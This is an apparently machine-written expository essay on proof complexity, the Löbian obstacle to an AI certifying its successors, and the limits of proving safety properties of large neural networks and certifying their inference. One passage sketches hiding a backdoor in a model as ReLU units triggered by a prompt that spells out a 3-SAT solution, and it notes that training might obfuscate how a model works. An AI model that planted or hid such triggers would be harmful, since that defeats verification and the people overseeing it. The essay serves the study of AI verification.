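*Random 3CNF formulas elude the Lovasz theta function* describes a simple algorithm that picks one variable x and looks at the clauses that contain it. If x is true, about half of these clauses are reduced to two variables, which gives more than n two-variable clauses. A random formula with that many two-variable clauses is almost always unsatisfiable, and this is easy to check. The same happens if x is false. *How to refute a random CSP* (2015) calls improving on n¹·⁵ a major open problem and says experts are divided on whether it is possible.

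### Pigeons and holes

A formula can require a long proof in one proof system and have a short proof in another. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle. If there are only n holes, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have one to themselves. We express the negation in propositional logic with a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, one clause per pigeon to say that it has a hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons to say that they don't share it. With 100 holes there are 10,100 variables and 505,101 clauses. The formula contains very little information, since a short program can print it given n.

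Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute these clauses. *Extended resolution* differs only in that we may introduce new variables as abbreviations, and this is enough to make the proof polynomial. Stephen Cook's proof removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. If another pigeon occupies the last hole, we move it to the hole of the last pigeon, and then take away the last pigeon and the last hole. The new variable for "pigeon i is now in hole j" abbreviates

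"pigeon i was in hole j, or pigeon i was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j".

We derive the same kind of clauses for n pigeons and n − 1 holes from the old clauses. After n − 1 rounds, the clauses require two pigeons to share one hole and also forbid it, which is a contradiction. The abbreviations let us write an induction in propositional logic. Without them, each round would have to restate the previous rounds in the original variables.

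### Is there a system in which every proof is short?

Nobody knows whether some proof system has a short proof of every true formula of propositional logic. Cook and Robert Reckhow made this question precise in the 1970s by defining a proof system as any polynomial-time method of checking proofs that accepts proofs of all the true formulas and of no others. A system with short proofs of all the true formulas exists exactly if NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that we can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" does. Satisfiability is in NP, because suitable values for the variables are a certificate, but it is not known whether unsatisfiability always has short certificates too.

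Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP, in which case every proof system has true formulas with only long proofs. This would also imply that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. (If P and NP were equal, the algorithm's calculation would certify both "yes" and "no" answers.) Whether P equals NP is still open in December 2026. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis is settled, and doesn't expect AI to resolve it soon. In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which doesn't settle P versus NP. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the result means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a relative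 of the determinant.

Even for Frege systems, the textbook systems with a few axiom schemas and modus ponens, nobody has proved that any family of formulas needs proofs of more than polynomial length, according to Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026). So we can't yet say that random formulas need long proofs in every reasonable system, only that they do in resolution and some other weak systems.

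Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI independently found a similar one. Krajíček points out that if such an algorithm searches for a solution and fails, the record of its run counts as a proof that there is none. Every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula therefore has a proof of less than exponential length in n, including the random formulas for which resolution needs exponential length. The result makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

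Pudlák shows that if NP = coNP, a single theory could prove the bounded consistency statements Con(m) for every consistent theory T of the usual kind, with proofs polynomial in m. He conjectures instead that if T proves that S is consistent, then S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(m) for T. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) discusses the example where T is S plus the axiom that S is consistent. A proof of the conjecture would also prove NP ≠ coNP, so it is probably very hard to find. It is not enough for T to be stronger than S. Pavel Hrubeš constructed true axioms that S can't prove, but when they are added to S to form T, S still has polynomial-length proofs of Con(m) for T.

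### Short proofs that are hard to find

Krajíček's measure of how much a proof adds to its statement also gives an exact way to study the cost of finding a proof. For a proof system P and a true formula τ, it is

i_P(τ) = min { |e| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : program e, given τ, prints a P-proof of τ within t steps },

where |e| is the length of the program in bits and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The number i_P(τ) determines the search time for τ fairly closely. Any search algorithm A is itself one of the programs, so i_P(τ) is at most |A| plus the logarithm of A's running time. A's running time is therefore at least about 2^(i_P(τ) − |A|). Conversely, one algorithm does nearly as well as possible on every formula. For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it tries every program e and time limit t with |e| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ = i, and stops when one of the programs prints a correct proof. It finishes within 2^(c · i_P(τ)) steps for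 some constant c.

A long proof always has a high i_P, because printing it takes time. To show that a short proof can have one too, Krajíček uses a function h that scrambles strings of n bits. Different strings have different results, and h is easy to compute but hard to reverse. (Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.) There is also a yes-or-no property of strings, the *hard bit*, that is easy to determine from x but that no fast algorithm can guess from h(x) much better than by tossing a coin. Now take a random string b, and let c be the hard bit of the string that h turns into b. The formula states:

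"If h(x) = b, then the hard bit of x is c."

Someone who knows the string a with h(a) = b can prove this easily. Since h gives different results for different strings, x must be a, and a short calculation shows that the hard bit of a is c. If P has polynomial-length proofs that h has this property, the whole proof has polynomial length.

Someone who doesn't know the value of a could search for a proof of either of two formulas, one with c = 0 and one with c = 1. Only one is true, so finding a proof reveals the hard bit. A fast search would therefore break h. So for nearly all b, i_P grows faster than any multiple of log n, and if reversing h takes close to exponential time, i_P is at least some power of n.

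An earlier version of the construction used the encryption function RSA, which is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard. In late November 2026 there were rumours that Anthropic had found a fast factoring algorithm, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the actual result was an impractical quantum attack on a different, little-used cipher.

For resolution, we can replace the cryptographic assumption with a weaker one. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can find resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. For now, we need some assumption to show that short proofs with a high i_P exist, because showing this unconditionally would prove P ≠ NP.

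Random formulas with n¹·⁴ clauses may be a natural example. They have polynomial-length proofs, but the known search method gives only an upper bound of about n⁰·² log n on i_P. Krajíček leaves open whether the true value is much lower. If it isn't, these formulas contain a large amount of random information and have short proofs that take more than polynomial time to find.

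## How can an agent prove a successor safe without predicting its choices?

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could not predict its moves. Anyone who could predict them would have played as well as the machine. The programmers still had good reason to expect strong moves, because they knew how the program searched for them. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Vingean reflection* to explain a problem an AI system faces when it designs another system or rewrites its own code. It has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the new system will do.

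This kind of reasoning is called *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote a technical report about it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes it as part of the problem of keeping self-improving systems aligned with human interests. General laws seem well suited to it because they cover cases that nobody has listed.

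### A law about every action

Suppose that the designer, or parent, is a program that acts on proofs in some theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, and that T can express what "safe" means. The parent is considering a successor that takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It could argue as follows:

1. For every action a, if the successor takes a, then T proves "a is safe".
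2. For every action a, if T proves "a is safe", then a is safe.
3. Therefore, for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

The parent can establish the opening premise by reading the successor's code. The proof doesn't depend on how many actions there are or on how the successor finds its proofs, so the successor can have a faster processor and a much better search method than the parent. Checking each situation separately would be infeasible, since even a successor whose only input is a black-and-white image of 1,000 pixels can face 2¹⁰⁰⁰ situations. In a comment on Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), Yudkowsky made it a rule that the successor's actions and sensor readings should appear in the parent's proof only as variables bound by "for all" or "there is".

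The argument fails at the premise that provably safe actions are safe. Most people believe this premise if T is Peano arithmetic, but the parent has to prove it in T.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 when a theory can prove such a premise. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem for Peano arithmetic, with □φ for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "φ has a proof":

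*If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.*

The proof resembles Gödel's, and it works for any theory T that includes Peano arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list:

1. Construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". By checking the proof of ψ, it also proves that T proves ψ. So T proves φ.
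3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
5. T has now proved ψ. By checking that proof, it proves □ψ, and φ follows.

Let b be an action that T can prove unsafe. If T could prove that all provably safe actions are safe, it could prove in particular that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove "b is safe". Since T also proves that b is unsafe, it would be inconsistent. So a consistent theory that can prove even one action unsafe can't prove the premise that all provably safe actions are safe.

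For actions that T can prove safe, the premise is easy to prove but useless, because the parent would need to find a safety proof for each action in advance, which it was trying to avoid. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013. It doesn't affect an observer who uses a stronger theory or assumes that T proves only true statements.

### Weaker theories for successors

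Fallenstein studied the problem through a game in which Professor Quirrell, a character from Harry Potter, shows the player a computer program each round. The player can take the winnings and stop, double the score and continue, or self-destruct. If the player doubles, the program just shown chooses the next move. Quirrell will make the player self-destruct if he can, so a player should accept a program, by doubling, only if it never self-destructs and accepts only programs that meet the same condition.

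One way round the obstacle is a chain of theories. Let PA(0) be Peano arithmetic, and let PA(n + 1) be PA(n) together with the schema

"if PA(n) proves C, then C",

where C can be any sentence. Let AI(n) be a player that accepts a program if it finds a proof in PA(n) that the program is safe. AI(7) accepts AI(6), because PA(7) includes the axiom that whatever PA(6) proves is true. But AI(7) can't accept itself by this reasoning, since PA(7) has no such axiom about its own theorems.

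Each successor therefore needs a weaker theory than its parent, and the chain ends at AI(0). We could start with n = 10¹⁰⁰ and never reach the end in practice. Even then, no AI in the chain could use this argument to accept a successor as strong as itself, although self-improvement is meant to produce a better one.

### One proof with an unknown number

Fallenstein's alternative uses one theory with a new constant K, which stands for an unspecified number. The first version adds to Peano arithmetic the schema

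"if PA(K) proves C, then C",

where C is any sentence that doesn't contain K. Suppose we have a proof in this theory that some program p is safe for K steps, meaning that no chain of accepted programs starting with p leads to self-destruction within K moves. If we replace K with 7 throughout, the schema becomes "if PA(7) proves C, then C", which belongs to PA(8). We get a proof in PA(8) that p is safe for 7 steps. Replacing K with 1,000 gives a proof in PA(1,001) that p is safe for 1,000 steps.

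As with other general laws, proving each instance adds only the extra symbols in its numerals. Fallenstein called this method the "parametric polymorphism trick", after the uniformity in programming languages that underlies Wadler's theorems.

The instantiation is correct, but Fallenstein's original proof that the player accepts itself had an error. The proof needed to substitute K − 1 for K inside the theory, but the function it used could insert only numerals, and K − 1 is an expression whose value the theory doesn't determine. A commenter questioned the step, and Fallenstein found the error while trying to explain that step.

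The repaired theory, which we can call P, has a different schema:

"if K > 0 and P proves C, then C⁻",

where C may contain K, and C⁻ is C with K − 1 in place of K. We can show by induction that all theorems of P are true, whatever number K stands for. For K = 0, the schema is trivially true, because its condition fails. Suppose that all theorems are true when K is n. If P proves C, then C is true for K = n, so C⁻ is true for K = n + 1. The schema is therefore true for n + 1 as well, and so is everything that follows from it.

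Let A be a player that goes through a fixed, enormous number of theorems of P and accepts a program p if one of them is "p is safe for K steps". P can prove that A itself is safe for K steps:

1. If A accepts p, then P proves "p is safe for K steps". This follows from A's code.
2. By the schema, if K > 0, then p is safe for K − 1 steps. (This needs a version of the schema that allows a variable for p.)
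3. A never self-destructs on its own move, and every program it accepts is safe for K − 1 steps. So A is safe for K steps.

The proof is short, so A finds it and accepts itself. The table shows what the same proof gives for different values of K.

| K | What holds for any program that A accepts | What follows for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | It is safe for 0 steps, which is no restriction | A does not self-destruct on its own move |
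| 2 | It is safe for 1 step | Neither A nor its immediate successor self-destructs |
| 1,000 | It is safe for 999 steps | No chain starting with A self-destructs within 1,000 moves |

The argument doesn't depend on how many theorems A examines, so A can also accept a variant that examines far more, even though A can't predict which programs that variant will accept.

### Objections to the construction

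Löb's theorem still doesn't apply, though several readers suspected it did. If C doesn't contain K, then C⁻ is C, and the schema gives "if K > 0 and P proves C, then C". This would be the forbidden premise without the condition K > 0, which P can't prove because all its theorems are true for K = 0. If K > 0 were added to the axioms and the schema referred to the enlarged theory, that theory would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's theorem, be inconsistent.

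A participant also suggested dropping K and using a schema about all numbers, which says that if the theory proves a formula for n + 1, the formula holds for n. The participant soon withdrew the suggestion, because the theory proves 4 > 3 and the schema would then imply 3 > 3. K has to be one fixed unknown, so that the theory can prove about K only what holds for every value of K.

The protection against Löb's theorem also makes P weak. If we replace K with 0 in any proof, all uses of the new schema become trivial, so P proves no sentence without K that Peano arithmetic can't prove. Given that A accepts p, P can prove only that p is safe for K − 1 steps, with K unknown. Only an outside observer, who knows that P's theorems are true for every K, can conclude that A is safe for any number of steps.

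Fallenstein also worried that the argument relied too much on the rounds of the game, and was unsure whether it would work for an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent's successor has to choose well among many actions, not just avoid a single fatal one.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed players that contain a description of their own code and accept a program if they can prove how it relates to themselves. Yudkowsky objected that such a player treats changes to itself as a special kind of action. If it built a copy of itself out of transistors, the special rule would not apply to that copy.

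*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 post, describes a simpler player X, which accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, because no number is less than itself. To see that X is safe, assume that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. X can't lose in one step, so neither can any Y that it accepts. Therefore X can't lose in two steps, so Y can't either, and so on. As with P, the observer assumes that provable statements are true, and X never has to prove it.

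### Trust in future probabilities

In the discussion of Fallenstein's post, Wei Dai suggested that an agent assigning probabilities to mathematical statements might not face an equivalent of Löb's theorem. Fallenstein expected similar paradoxes to arise anyway. Later work partly supports both views.

A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns a probability to each mathematical sentence on each day, while a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. Levine explains its defining condition by treating the probabilities as market prices. The condition is that no polynomial-time trader that can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

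*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts two kinds of self-trust. For a reasoner that only makes deductions, self-trust would mean proving "if I prove φ at some point, then φ is true", which leads to the contradiction described above. A logical inductor has a weaker property. Let P_m(φ) be its probability for φ on some future day m, and let E_n be its expected value for a quantity on day n. For any threshold p, Theorem 4.12.4 of *Logical Induction* (2016) gives

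E_n[φ × I(P_m(φ) > p)] ≳ p × E_n[I(P_m(φ) > p)].

Here φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and I rises continuously from 0 to 1 as P_m(φ) passes through a narrow range just above p. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to zero as n grows. Roughly, the inductor's present probability for φ, conditional on its future probability for φ being above 95%, is at least 95%, even if its present unconditional probability for φ is low.

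Self-trust has to rely on a narrow range for the future probability instead of its exact value because of sentences like "on day m, my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If that probability will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so an inductor given the exact value should assign the sentence a probability near zero, which differs from its future probability. An inductor given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5 assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.5, so the two agree.

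The theorem holds only in the limit and is about the later beliefs of the same algorithm, so a parent couldn't use it to certify a particular successor or approve a different design. An agent with accurate beliefs about φ could also still have unsafe goals.

### Agents with limited proof length

Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length k. For any particular k and φ, a theory can prove "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ". If such a proof exists, it establishes φ, and if none exists, checking every text of up to k symbols proves that. A parent can therefore prove the missing premise for a successor with a fixed limit. But for an action that T can prove unsafe, this premise implies that T has no short proof of a contradiction. As with Friedman's statements Con(m), the length of the proof is then at least some fixed power of k, so the parent's proof must get longer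 as the successor's limit rises.

A premise that covers all proof-length limits uniformly leads back to Löb's theorem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version for statements p(k) that depend on a number k. Suppose a theory proves, for all large k at once, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k)". If f grows fast enough compared with log k, the theory proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. The growth condition is needed because applying a general law to a particular k takes roughly log k symbols, which must fit within the limit f(k).

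Proofs can help two programs cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose a program reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate. If there is a short enough proof that two copies of this program cooperate with each other, both copies will find it and cooperate. Given this, Critch's theorem shows that they do cooperate for all sufficiently large k, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first.

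How large k must be is an open problem. Levine asks how much longer the shortest proof of φ can be than a given proof of □φ → φ, and notes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would let us calculate a sufficient k, rather than just show that one exists.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, verified proof-based cooperation in Lean. They also settled what happens when a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate plays against its mirror image, which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two must choose opposite actions. Since its proofs establish only true statements, the original program never cooperates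 with a defector. It therefore defects, and its mirror image cooperates. The argument holds for every limit k on proof length, without tracing either program's search.

### What a gate can guarantee

The parent in these examples acts as a gate that accepts or rejects proposed successors. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every other update. For any such gate, they construct a program that runs the gate on the program's own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. The result still allows a gate that accepts only updates with a safety proof, because such a gate may reject some good updates.

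*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property will survive a system's next modification. It concludes that lasting, algorithmically verifiable safety is incompatible with unrestricted self-modification. But an agent can restrict its self-modification by declining changes that come without a proof. Amin proposes this kind of restriction for self-modifying programs in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*.

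Moser and colleagues show that when the testing time per candidate and the number of candidates are limited, exhaustive testing finds an improvement whenever one exists, as measured by the bounded test. But they also construct a chain of updates in which every update raises the test score and lowers true performance. A guarantee about each step therefore protects the whole chain only if it concerns the property we care about. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor, and only over a bounded period.

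We can also keep the checker outside the system that changes. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent that writes mathematical proofs can rewrite its own code, but a fixed program rechecks every final proof in Lean. The program does not rely on the agent's reports of success, and it rejects commands that could replace the assigned theorem. No version of the agent has to prove that Lean is sound, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. This works because a small program can check a proof completely, which is not true of most actions in the world.

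The results about proof-based successors assume that someone has defined "safe" in a formal language and that the successor's code visibly requires a proof before every action. We can verify that a short program meets the second condition by reading the few lines that check for a proof, but a trained neural network has no such lines, and its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Demski adds in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property rarely passes from agent to successor on its own, because the argument that it will pass relies on other properties that must also persist.

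## What would a short proof about a trillion-parameter model be?

The claim that a particular model has a property P contains the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A trillion weights at 8 bits each come to 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte, which is about 2.4 million times the length of RAND's number in bits. For P, we can take something exact, such as "no prompt of 1,000 tokens makes this model output the string s". (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of such prompts is

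100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

Suppose P follows from a general law in which the weights occur once. Applying the law adds two copies of the weights, so the proof's length is two terabytes plus the length of the law. No proof that spells out the weights could be much shorter. Someone who read a megabyte a day, about one thick book, would need about 5,500 years to finish it, though a computer can read it in minutes. A proof that checked each prompt separately, using one symbol per prompt, would be about 10⁴⁹⁸⁸ times as long.

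| Quantity | Size for a trillion weights |
| --- | --- |
| Length of the claim | 8 × 10¹² bits |
| Running the model on one prompt of 1,000 tokens | About 2 × 10¹⁵ operations |
| Training it on 20 trillion tokens | About 10²⁶ operations |
| Running it on every prompt of 1,000 tokens | About 2 × 10⁵⁰¹⁵ operations |

These figures assume one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, and three times as much computation per token in training. Models that use only some of their weights for each token need less.

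We call a proof about a network *compact* if checking it takes much less computation than running the network on every input. This is a weak requirement, since even a proof with 10²⁵⁰⁰ symbols meets it. An easy proof, in the sense of the opening example, would be a few terabytes long and take little more work to check than to read. The computation used in training lies between these two and is a reasonable practical limit, because a developer who can afford to train a model can probably afford one check that takes a similar amount of computation.

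### How much information the weights contain

The weights may contain much less information than their length suggests. A program containing the training code, the training data and the random seed can rerun the training and print the weights, as long as it also fixes details that affect rounding, such as the order of additions. The Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is therefore at most the length of this program.

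The clearest example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to determine everything about AlphaZero. All three would fit in a small file, while AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of weights.

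For language models the same bound is much weaker, because the program has to contain the data. Twenty trillion tokens take about 330 trillion bits, forty times as many as our trillion weights take. Even if we compressed the text to 2 bits per token, it would take five times as many bits as the weights. The training recipe therefore doesn't show that a language model's weights are compressible, though they may be compressible for other reasons.

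One such reason is that, as ARC's researcher notes, any strange property of a model lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that fewer than one in 2ᶜ possible weight settings has a property P, and that a short program can test for P. If our model has P, we can identify its weights by their place in a list of the settings that have P, which takes about c fewer bits than writing the weights out. If random weights almost never give a model that is both capable and harmless, the weights of such a model must be compressible. But we need to know that the model has P before we can use this description, and recovering the weights from it would mean testing an astronomical number of other settings.

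A short description doesn't make a proof easy either. A program of a few kilobytes can start with 256 zeros, apply SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, 10²⁶ times, and print the result. But nobody knows a way to find the last bit of that result without doing most of the work. Similarly, if we start a proof from our model's training code, we have to follow some 10²⁶ operations to reach the weights, and then we still have to prove that the weights have P. We could avoid this only with a theorem about everything that the training procedure can produce.

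ARC's researcher suggests looking for a series of intermediate descriptions of AlphaZero, starting with a short program that takes very long to run and continuing with progressively longer, faster ones. Together, these programs might describe the network's structure in a way that helps predict its behaviour. The researcher calls these ideas half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

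The same overview uses a measure called *sophistication*, which separates structure from noise. An object's sophistication is, informally, the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the object is a typical member. RAND's digits have high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication, since "a random million-digit number" captures everything important about them. If a model's weights were a typical member of a simple set, we could try to prove that every member of the set has P, and the proof wouldn't have to describe the noise. This wouldn't work if even a few members lacked P.

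### Networks that encode hard problems

Some networks have properties that are hard to prove because the network encodes a hard problem. Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, each of which takes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A typical property is that no input in a given region produces an output in a forbidden region.

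We can see where the hardness comes from in a set of test networks that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe. Each one encodes a random 3-SAT formula in a single layer of ReLU units. One way to build such a network is as follows:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
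2. For each clause, add a unit that is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "p or not q or r" this is ReLU(q − p − r), which is 1 only when q is true and p and r are false.
3. Let one output be 1 minus the sum of these units. It reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. For each variable p, add the units ReLU(p) and ReLU(2p − 1). Their difference is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
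5. Let the other output be the sum of these differences. It is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The statement "no input makes the first output 1 and the other output 0" is then true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has c + 2v units. A random formula with 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses therefore becomes a network with 8,000 units, which is tiny by current standards. Resolution proofs that such formulas are unsatisfiable nevertheless have exponential length.

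If a network misbehaves on some input, that input is a short proof that the network is unsafe, and we can check it by running the network once. But unless NP = coNP, in every proof system there are safe networks, ones that never misbehave on any input, whose shortest proofs of safety are very long.

Someone could also plant our 8,000 units in a trillion-parameter model so that it misbehaves exactly when the prompt spells out a solution to the formula. If the formula has no solution, the planted units never do any harm, but proving the model safe requires proving that no solution exists. ARC's researcher worries more generally that training could hide how a model works. Most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so well that no fast algorithm can learn from its code how it works. If training could do the same to a model, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the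 worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record new structure as it forms.

But NP-completeness is a result about the hardest networks in a large class, and ordinary training isn't designed to encode random formulas. Katz and colleagues found practice much easier than the worst case when they studied 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU units, and each unit can be on or off, so splitting into cases could give 2³⁰⁰ subproblems, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm delays splitting as long as possible, and it could ignore many of the units altogether. It proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

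### What verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests programs that try to prove such properties or find counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues report on the sixth, held in 2025, which had 25 sets of problems. The table shows some of the networks, though the programs didn't necessarily solve every problem about them.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that the property covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
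| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Images that differ from a given one in between one and all 150,528 pixel values |
| Image generators joined to a second network that judges the image | Up to 68 million | Small ranges of five numbers |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of at most 1/255 in each of 3,072 pixel values |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five sensor readings |
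| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Boxes in a 30-dimensional space that contain variants of given sentences |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded space with two to six dimensions |

The largest network has about 1/7,000 as many weights as our trillion-parameter model. The transformers, which are closest in design to a language model, have less than 1/13,000,000 as many. Their proposers made them narrow and only two or three layers deep because transformers are hard to verify.

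The number of weights also understates the gap. For the larger networks, the properties cover either a few free inputs or inputs close to one image. Only very small networks came with a property that had to hold throughout the system's operating space, which is the kind of claim we want to make about all prompts. Sasaki (2026) describes a related competition for neural networks that control a physical system, where the property concerns how the network and the system behave together over time.

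The winning program in 2025, α,β-CROWN, analyzes a whole region of inputs at once. For each unit in the network, it calculates linear functions that bound the unit's value from above and below. If the bounds on the output are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into cases and tries again. It solved 2,575 problems, proving that the property holds in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082.

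The competition doesn't yet require those 1,493 results to come with a proof that another program can check. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network, although some worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. Three of the seven programs gave a total of 62 wrong or unsupported answers, and 55 of those came from a program that samples inputs and can miss violations. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

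### Certificates for long computations

Cryptographers have found a way to make a model's computation easy to check, even when the model has hundreds of billions of weights. In a *succinct argument*, a prover carries out a long computation and produces a small certificate that the result is correct. Anyone can check the certificate with far less work than repeating the computation would take.

Many of these systems rely on the *sumcheck protocol*, in which a prover claims that a low-degree polynomial g(x₁, ..., xₙ) sums to H over all 2ⁿ ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

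1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X), which should be the same sum with x₁ replaced by X and only the other variables added up.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H, and picks a random element r₁ of a large finite field.
3. The prover now has to show that the sum with x₁ = r₁ equals g₁(r₁). This claim has one variable fewer, and the two repeat the procedure for x₂, x₃ and so on.
4. After n rounds, the verifier only needs the value of g at the single point (r₁, ..., rₙ).

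A prover who starts with a false total has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round. The prover can escape detection only if, in some round, the wrong polynomial and the right one agree at the random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the chance of this in each round is at most d divided by the size of the field. A sum of about a trillion terms takes 40 rounds, and with degree 3 and a field of 2¹²⁴ elements, the total chance that a false claim is accepted is below 2⁻¹¹⁷. The same principle made random axioms about polynomials useful for shortening proofs.

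To apply the method to a language model, the provider publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets the provider then prove that the committed model produced a given response. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another such system. The figures for FlashProve come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

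| | Sable | FlashProve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Tokens covered by one proof | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Cost of proving, compared with running the model | 50 times, or about 90 times against a standard fast server | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of the proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
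| Time to check on one CPU core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |

At 4 bits per weight, Llama 4 Maverick takes up about 200 gigabytes, roughly 10,000 times the size of the proof. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, but this proof can be shorter than the weights because the statement contains only their fingerprint. A 256-bit fingerprint can't uniquely identify a terabyte of weights, because an astronomical number of other settings share it, and some of them surely give different responses. The certificate therefore shows only that the prover has weights with this fingerprint that lead to this response. Its chance of being wrong is at most 2⁻¹⁰³ on Solberg's analysis, and it relies on the assumption that nobody can find two sets of weights with the same fingerprint.

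Both systems prove a statement about a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because floating-point results can vary from one machine to another. This version differs slightly from the original, and Solberg found that their most likely next tokens matched at 86.3% of positions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead checks a random sample of the original floating-point calculations, but at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

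Each of these certificates proves that a certain model gave a certain response to a certain prompt, not that the model is safe. The response may well have been harmful. We could certify a test on a million prompts in the same way, with roughly 50 to 100 times as much computation as the test itself. We can't do this for all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, because someone has to run the computation before anyone can certify it, and the prover's work grows in proportion to the computation.

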